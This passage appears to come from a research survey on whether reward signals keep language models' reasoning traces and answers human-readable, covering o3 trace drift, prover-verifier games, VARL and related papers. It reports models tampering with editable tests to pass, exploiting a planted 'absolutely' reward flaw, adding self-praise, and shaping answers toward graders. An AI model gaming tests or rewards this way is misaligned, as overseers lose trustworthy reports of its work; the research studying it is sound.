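The explanation closest to the anchor hypothesis is that training puts no pressure on the reasoning trace itself. One researcher who worked on the o3 statistics argues that rewarding outcomes changes what words mean unless developers take steps to prevent it, and cites as evidence new terms in o3's reasoning whose meanings shifted during capability training. The obvious objection is that many models have readable reasoning. The reply is that their developers may have trained the traces directly without disclosing it.

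According to participants in the discussion, Anthropic has said that it applied rewards to traces in models before Claude 4.5 and fine-tuned later models on traces from the earlier ones. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that technical errors exposed the traces to supervision in a small fraction of training episodes. Readable Claude traces therefore can't show what a checker does by itself. But nostalgebraist points out that if every readable trace is attributed to intervention, while unreadable traces are taken to confirm that drift is the default, no observation of a finished model could ever count against the theory. Evidence would have to come from training runs whose details are public, as with DeepSeek's test of its language-consistency reward.

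Training on the reasoning trace does not always make it more readable. OpenAI's safety training for o3 included SFT on reasoning traces, and the same researcher reports that, to everyone's surprise, this step was largely responsible for repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Traces from before the safety training were less degenerate, though still far from ordinary English. These strings are the most quoted sign of drift under a checker, but they may have come mainly from imitation learning.

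Pressure for brevity would work through the reward. If developers add even a tiny penalty per token, GRPO will favour terser responses in any group where every answer is correct, just as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward penalises slight language mixing in such groups. This could explain telegraphic prose, but not why o3 would repeat a meaningless word, since repetition makes a trace longer.

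Novelty could explain some of the variation between tasks. Mythos 5's strangest text appeared in long attempts at one card puzzle, and Sullivan and Koller found drift on GSM8K only in the models that had to learn something new. But Anthropic does not report how well Mythos 5 could solve the puzzle at the start of training, so the cause may be the length of the traces rather than unfamiliarity.

In principle, it is easy to test whether strange words contribute to the reasoning by deleting or paraphrasing them. One user ran a related test by putting odd words that o3 often uses into its prompt. o3 ignored them and carried out the request, but when the user substituted other random words, o3 commented on the nonsense in its trace and its answer changed. This suggests that o3 treats its own odd words as filler. However, a model may treat a word in a prompt differently from the same word in its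 own reasoning, and the user had no way to test the second case. Participants on both sides agree that long repetitions are probably useless, but they disagree about the isolated terms.

Useless habits can survive because they happen to accompany correct answers, as language mixing can. Shorthand with a function would look different. Mythos 5's notes on the card puzzle are hard to follow, but a line that moves the king of clubs to "t2" or the eight of hearts to a "cell" apparently records a real move. A person who had worked on the same puzzle for an hour might write something similar.

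This possibility complicates the idea of an anchor. According to one commenter, *The Unintelligibility is Ours* argues that a model's apparent shorthand may come from what it has learned about human shorthand, and need not be an efficient code of its own. Another commenter compares o3's traces from before safety training to private notes typed on a phone, which nobody else could read. Such text has moved away from published prose towards another kind of human writing. As with the mixed-language answer about the pens, a KL penalty might allow it even where a rater would object.

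More than one cause can operate at once, and the card puzzle fits at least three. But the type of reward directly affects only one cause, the lack of pressure on the trace, and there it matters less than what the reward covers.

### Dense prose in final answers

A preference model should influence final answers most, since raters read them and the model scores them. If it is a strong anchor, final answers would stay easy to follow even if the hidden reasoning changed.

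The evidence from Mythos 5 is mixed. Anthropic pays workers to choose between responses, among other tasks, and uses their work to improve its models. But people who tried Mythos 5 before its release complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it explained what it was doing less often. Earlier models had drawn similar complaints. These complaints, along with the overused words and grammatical habits of other instruction-tuned assistants, are evidence against the idea that preference training reliably keeps a model's prose close to what people find natural.

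The complaints are anecdotal, and Anthropic does not say how much of the training used preferences. Reinforcement learning on long technical tasks may have pushed the answers towards the same terse style as the traces, and preference training may have only partly prevented this. Scorers can also distort an answer directly. Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 sometimes considers, without writing it down, how a grader will judge its work, and that this leads it to stress in words how well it is following instructions.

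Even so, Mythos 5's replies, though dense, are much more readable than its worst traces. Preference scores or SFT on well-written replies may be the reason. For tool calls, a checker could be enough, because a command written in private jargon would fail.

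## Adding a learned signal of human-likeness to a checker

If learned scores keep a policy close to human-like text, adding one to a checker should reduce drift. Researchers have tried several versions of this, and some worked well. Unlike ordinary preference models, the most successful scorers either test whether a weaker reader can check the text or compare the text with examples, and they keep learning from the policy's output during training.

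### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how training only for correctness affects people's ability to follow a model's solutions. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic, with a checker as the reward and a small KL penalty. The model had already been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. During training its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Later they became "largely unintelligible", although the answers were still correct.

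Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid. They could do this reliably for the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on questions the model often got wrong. Length could explain some of the difficulty, since even a clear solution is hard to check in 45 seconds if it is long. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a checker can make a readable model hard for people to follow, despite the fine-tuning and the small penalty.

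To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller language model, the verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. The large model, the prover, earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Both models restart from their initial weights in each round, but the verifier also trains on solutions from earlier provers, so it learns to recognise tricks that worked before.

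Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

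The verifier seems to help because text that lets a weak model tell correct solutions from incorrect ones also helps a hurried person do so, though the verifier does not measure resemblance to human writing. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions with poor legibility.

A learned score used alone, as in RLHF, helped readers less. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly. The accuracy result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

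Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver only for correctness, then trained a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a single model trained in the older way. Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people, and they note that the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. Their method also does not stop the solver's own text from drifting away from human-like writing. A reader of the rewritten solution learns why the answer might be right, but not necessarily how the solver reached it.

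### Multiplying correctness by human-likeness

Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT tested human-likeness more directly with VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which they introduced in *Right in the Right Way*. VARL trains a discriminator alongside the policy. This is a model that estimates the probability that a text came from a set of human examples and not from the policy. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

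R(x, y) = C(x, y) × D(φ(y), x)

where C is 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise, D is the discriminator's probability, and φ(y) is whatever part or description of the response the discriminator reads. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy's starting model with a classification layer added. It learns only from policy responses that pass the checker, so it has to find differences between correct responses and human ones and can't just learn to spot mistakes.

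The table applies this to the three answers about Mina's change, using made-up discriminator probabilities. The MIT researchers subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages here are calculated the same way.

| Response | Checker | Discriminator | Product | Advantage | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain English | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.30 | 1.5 | +0.47 |
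| Correct, mixed languages | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 1.1 | +0.07 |
| Wrong, plain English | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.5 | −0.53 |

The product discourages the mixed-language answer, while the simple sum still reinforces it slightly. The sum would also discourage mixing if the discriminator had more than 1.25 times the checker's weight, but above 2.5 times, the wrong answer in plain English would get a higher reward than the correct mixed one. With the product, a wrong answer always gets zero reward, and developers have no weight to tune. But when every response in a group is wrong, the product gives the policy no information about style, whereas a sum would.

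The discriminator's judgment also depends on how the policy currently writes. If a feature appears in a share h of human texts and a share p of the policy's correct ones, the ideal discriminator gives texts with that feature the probability

D = h / (h + p)

Suppose 10 per cent of human stories and 50 per cent of the policy's stories are ominous. An ominous story then scores 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and any other story scores 0.9/1.4, or 0.64, so training makes ominous stories rarer. When the policy's share reaches 10 per cent, both kinds score 0.5 and training no longer pushes the share in either direction. If the share falls to 2 per cent, an ominous story scores 0.83, and training makes ominous stories more common again. A preference model with typicality bias has no such balancing point, because it scores typical text higher however common that text has become.

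The average reward is the share of responses that pass the checker times the average D among those responses. With an ideal discriminator, this average D is 0.5 when the policy's correct responses match the human examples, and lower otherwise. The researchers considered replacing D with the log odds, ln[D/(1 − D)]. The average log odds is never positive, so a policy that differed from people could raise its average reward by answering fewer questions correctly.

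### Bug fixes, stories and an editable test

In the first of three experiments, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 repairs by human programmers. The prompt told the model not to rewrite programs from scratch. With VARL, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, and the sizes of the edits closely matched those of human repairs. The model trained with RLVR reached similar accuracy but largely failed to follow the instruction and rewrote whole programs, which the unit tests did not penalise. Training with SFT, or with a discriminator but no checker, kept edits small but barely improved accuracy. The model apparently learned the style of a repair from human examples much more easily than it learned correctness.

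The second experiment, on writing stories, used a language model in place of a real checker. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared each story with a human-written one for the same prompt, and the policy earned a reward if its story won. The researchers call training on this reward alone RLVR, but it is closer to RLHF with a prompted judge. They used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, and training on the judge's reward alone did slightly better.

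That small advantage came with a large change in style. More than half of the stories from the policy trained on the judge's reward alone were ominous, compared with 10 per cent of human stories, and 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. They also varied the least and were the furthest from human stories across 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. Rewarding a policy for stories that a judge prefers to human ones did not keep it close to human writing. This is evidence against the second claim in the anchor hypothesis, although a judge fitted to people's choices might have rewarded different stories.

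VARL's discriminator received short descriptions of the stories' plot, style and tone, written by Gemini, rather than the stories themselves. When the researchers gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. The descriptions covered some of the same qualities that GPT-5.5 later measured, so that test somewhat favours VARL. It shows that the stories matched human ones in tone and similar features, but is weaker evidence that their sentences did.

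The third experiment used an arithmetic game in which the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example 54/2 + 29 = 56. The model returned two files, one with its solution and one with the test for checking it. The model was supposed to leave the test unchanged, but it could earn the reward by editing the test to accept any answer.

| Training | Responses that passed only by tampering |
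|---|---|
| RLVR without a KL penalty, or with β = 0.001 or 0.01 | Over 96% in every case |
| VARL | 1% |

VARL also raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, almost as high as when the model was trained with a test it could not edit. Tampering appeared around step 30 but soon declined, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to associate it with the policy.

The KL penalty's failure fits the earlier calculation that a policy can change its behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence. About 10 per cent of the example solutions tampered with the test. If the model cheated that often after SFT, always cheating would add only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the divergence. At β = 0.01 the penalty would be 0.023, far too small to offset a reward of 1.

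The game also shows why multiplying the two scores can work better than adding them. A tampered solution that the discriminator recognises earns nearly 0 if the scores are multiplied but about 1 if they are added, which is more than an honest failure earns. In the experiments, adding the scores worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing, but much less well in the game.

Adding a learned signal of human-likeness can work when the main reward is harder to cheat. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play chords alongside a live melody. A reward for harmonic coherence alone tended to produce trivial, repetitive accompaniment. They added a discriminator's reward of −ln(1 − D) and retrained the discriminator as the model changed. The accompaniment became more varied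 and more coherent, and a study with expert musicians supported the result.

The arithmetic result is not evidence about human writing, since another model, o4-mini, wrote the examples. The final tampering rate was also well below the 10 per cent rate in the examples. An ideal discriminator would have favoured tampering when the rate was below 10 per cent, so the real one was evidently cruder than the theory assumes, which helped keep tampering low in this case.

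More important for the anchor hypothesis, the discriminator never received a reasoning trace. The researchers removed the traces from the bug fixes and arithmetic solutions before passing them to the discriminator, and the story model wrote none. One published trace from the arithmetic game lists failed attempts in plain English until it reaches 54/2 + 29, but the paper does not measure whether traces drifted. Extending VARL to traces would require examples of human reasoning, which are scarce. The bug-fixing data, for instance, contained only finished code.

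### Why a scorer should keep learning

A preference model in RLHF normally stays fixed while the policy changes. In the ominous-story example, a discriminator frozen when half of the policy's stories were ominous would keep scoring ominous stories at 0.17 and others at 0.64. The policy would then learn to avoid ominous stories altogether, and so write them less often than humans do.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared frozen discriminators with ones that kept learning. They trained smaller models to write like GPT-5-Chat, using only its responses. With a frozen discriminator, the model being trained began exploiting the discriminator's scores after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no such exploitation through the end of training.

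Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive what a retrained discriminator ideally learns. If it trains with the same Bradley–Terry loss as a preference model, and always sees the target writer's response as the winner and the policy's as the loser, its best score is

r(x, y) = ln [τ(y | x) / π(y | x)] + c(x)

where τ is the target writer's distribution, π is the policy's, and c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Apart from that constant, the average of this score over the policy's responses is −KL(π ‖ τ). The ordinary KL penalty has the same form, with the reference model in place of the target writer. A discriminator trained on human examples is thus an approximate KL penalty towards human writing, which developers could not otherwise compute.

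Such a penalty averages over the policy's responses, whereas Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift averages over human-written text. A policy that wrote only one kind of human text might therefore receive a modest penalty despite large drift by their measure.

A discriminator that keeps training can also forget faults it used to penalise. Ma and colleagues describe a policy that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. If the discriminator trains only on the latest responses, it gets few examples of invented facts and may stop penalising them, so the policy can start inventing facts again. Mixing in older responses solves this. Suppose the target writer gives good answers 80 per cent of the time and the current policy 20 per cent. The ideal score for a good answer is then 2.77 higher than for a bad one. If half of the discriminator's training responses come from earlier policies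 that gave good answers half the time, the gap falls to 2.01, and the reward reacts less to the policy's latest change.

In their experiments, this mixing improved the average win rate by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. VARL uses a similar mixture and pauses the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the latest responses is at least 80 per cent, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. The MIT researchers still list instability as one of the method's main problems.

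Retraining also helps scorers that judge quality. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics with a fixed reward model collapsed around step 120. Its reward rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58 to below 52 per cent. When the reward model was trained alongside the policy, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05 per cent. Training with a rule-based checker was also stable, so the checker did not have the weakness that retraining removed.

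To keep up with the policy, a preference model needs new judgments, while a discriminator needs only the original examples and the policy's latest text. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated collecting new judgments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared responses from the latest policy, and they trained a new, much smaller reward model on the results. Combining the comparisons from every round worked best. The reward models became more robust, but the gains shrank after three rounds, and every design still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

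A fixed scorer can still be useful if it compares each response with a particular example. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen discriminator to compare the policy's sentences with a larger model's response to the same prompt. Adding the discriminator's score to GRPO raised instruction-following results from 74.1 to 79.6 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 86.9 to 88.2 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter one. But it did little to prevent the smaller model's loss in coding performance. GRPO alone lowered that model's coding score from 32.6 to 17.6 per cent, and GRPO with the discriminator lowered it to 19.8 per cent. As with GPT-5-Chat, the target text came from a model rather than a person.

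### Preference scores after free reasoning

A preference model can also be the main reward for a policy that reasons before it answers. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* describes 40 training runs with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the reasoning runs, the policy responded to ordinary user requests by writing a trace and then an answer, and a frozen preference model scored only the answer. Some runs began after SFT and others directly from a base model, as with R1-Zero. The reasoning runs are one of the four kinds needed to separate the effect of the reward's source from the effect of which text it scores.

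To study how the traces planned an answer, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini compare one Llama model's traces before and after reinforcement learning. Beforehand, the model tended to outline sections and subsections in order. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints first, grouped related ideas, and revised earlier parts of the plan. In a Llama run that started from a base model, traces and answers both grew longer. These changes resemble the habits of good writers, but the paper reports no measure of readability or language mixing.

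We should not read much into the lack of reported gibberish. The main runs had a KL penalty of 0.001 and lasted only 120 steps, while DeepSeek's smaller version of the R1-Zero experiment lasted more than 10,000 steps, so a slow drift in the traces could easily have gone unnoticed.

The answers did pick up habits that the preference model rewarded. In runs that began after SFT and used reasoning, the share of Llama's answers that ended with an attempt to prolong the conversation rose by 23 percentage points. The share that contained self-praise, such as calling the response comprehensive, rose by 22 points. Without reasoning, the increases were 18 and 11 points, but the model added more bullet points.

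The researchers also planted a flaw in the scorer by adding half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Free reasoning did not protect the policy from the flaw, and the reasoning model exploited it sooner. After 70 steps, 96 per cent of the reasoning model's responses contained the word, compared with 19 per cent for the model without reasoning. By step 100, both were at about 95 per cent.

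A further experiment used the same fine-tuned Llama model and training settings with a preference model, a checker, or both. The preference model scored chat responses, the checker scored mathematics, and the combined run alternated between the two. The table gives results for the reasoning models. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to one from GPT-4.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
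|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 18.8% | 29.7% |
| Preference model on chat | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| Both, alternating | 24.0% | 39.0% |
| Checker on mathematics | 24.7% | 28.5% |

Combining the rewards kept most of the improvement in mathematics and some of the improvement in chat. The runs also come close to the comparison needed to test the anchor hypothesis, because they differ only in their prompts and reward. Using the preference model on the mathematics prompts as well would leave the reward as the only difference. Extending the runs to thousands of steps and testing whether people or weaker models can follow the traces would reveal much more about whether a preference model that scores only answers restrains reasoning.

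### Combining a checker with a preference model

Developers already combine checked and learned rewards on the same response. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025), a report on a model that handles images and text, describes a weighted sum of four rewards, for accuracy, format, lack of repetition and human preference. The preference scores come from a reward model and are standardised within the responses to each prompt. The developers removed the KL penalty to improve stability, so only the rewards were left to restrain the policy's style. Since two of the rewards are rules for format and repetition, good prose from such a model would not by itself be evidence that the preference reward is an anchor.

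*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that naively combining the reward model's and checker's scores performed poorly, and that policies quickly drove up the score of a reward model used alone. Its method ties the reward model's scores to the checker's verdict. On problems whose answers are hard to verify, this method scored 56.5, compared with 54.5 and 54.0 for two language models used as checkers.

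*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses first by correctness and uses a preference score only to order responses that are equally correct. As with VARL's product, a pleasing wrong answer can't rank above a correct one. This method improved performance on mathematics and two medical tasks.

Even when correctness comes first, the learned score determines the whole update if every response in a group is correct, as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward does. Such groups become more common as the policy improves, so flaws in the preference model may matter most on problems the policy has already mastered.

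A reward can work without putting correctness first. Kirchner and colleagues gave correct solutions the verifier's score and wrong ones a fixed penalty, much as VARL does. This worked less well than a reward that also penalised correct solutions if they were less convincing than average. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. VARL has no sneaky prover, and its discriminator is meant to detect style, so it may not have the same problem.

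*G3PO* uses a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its result. Such a model can therefore affect text that an answer-only preference model does not score, such as the reasoning in DeepSeek's final training stage, where the helpfulness score covered only the summary. But a model that scores steps does not necessarily favor clear ones. When Roytburg and colleagues scored correct traces with a reward model trained to grade mathematical steps, its scores did not identify the traces that weaker models could use.
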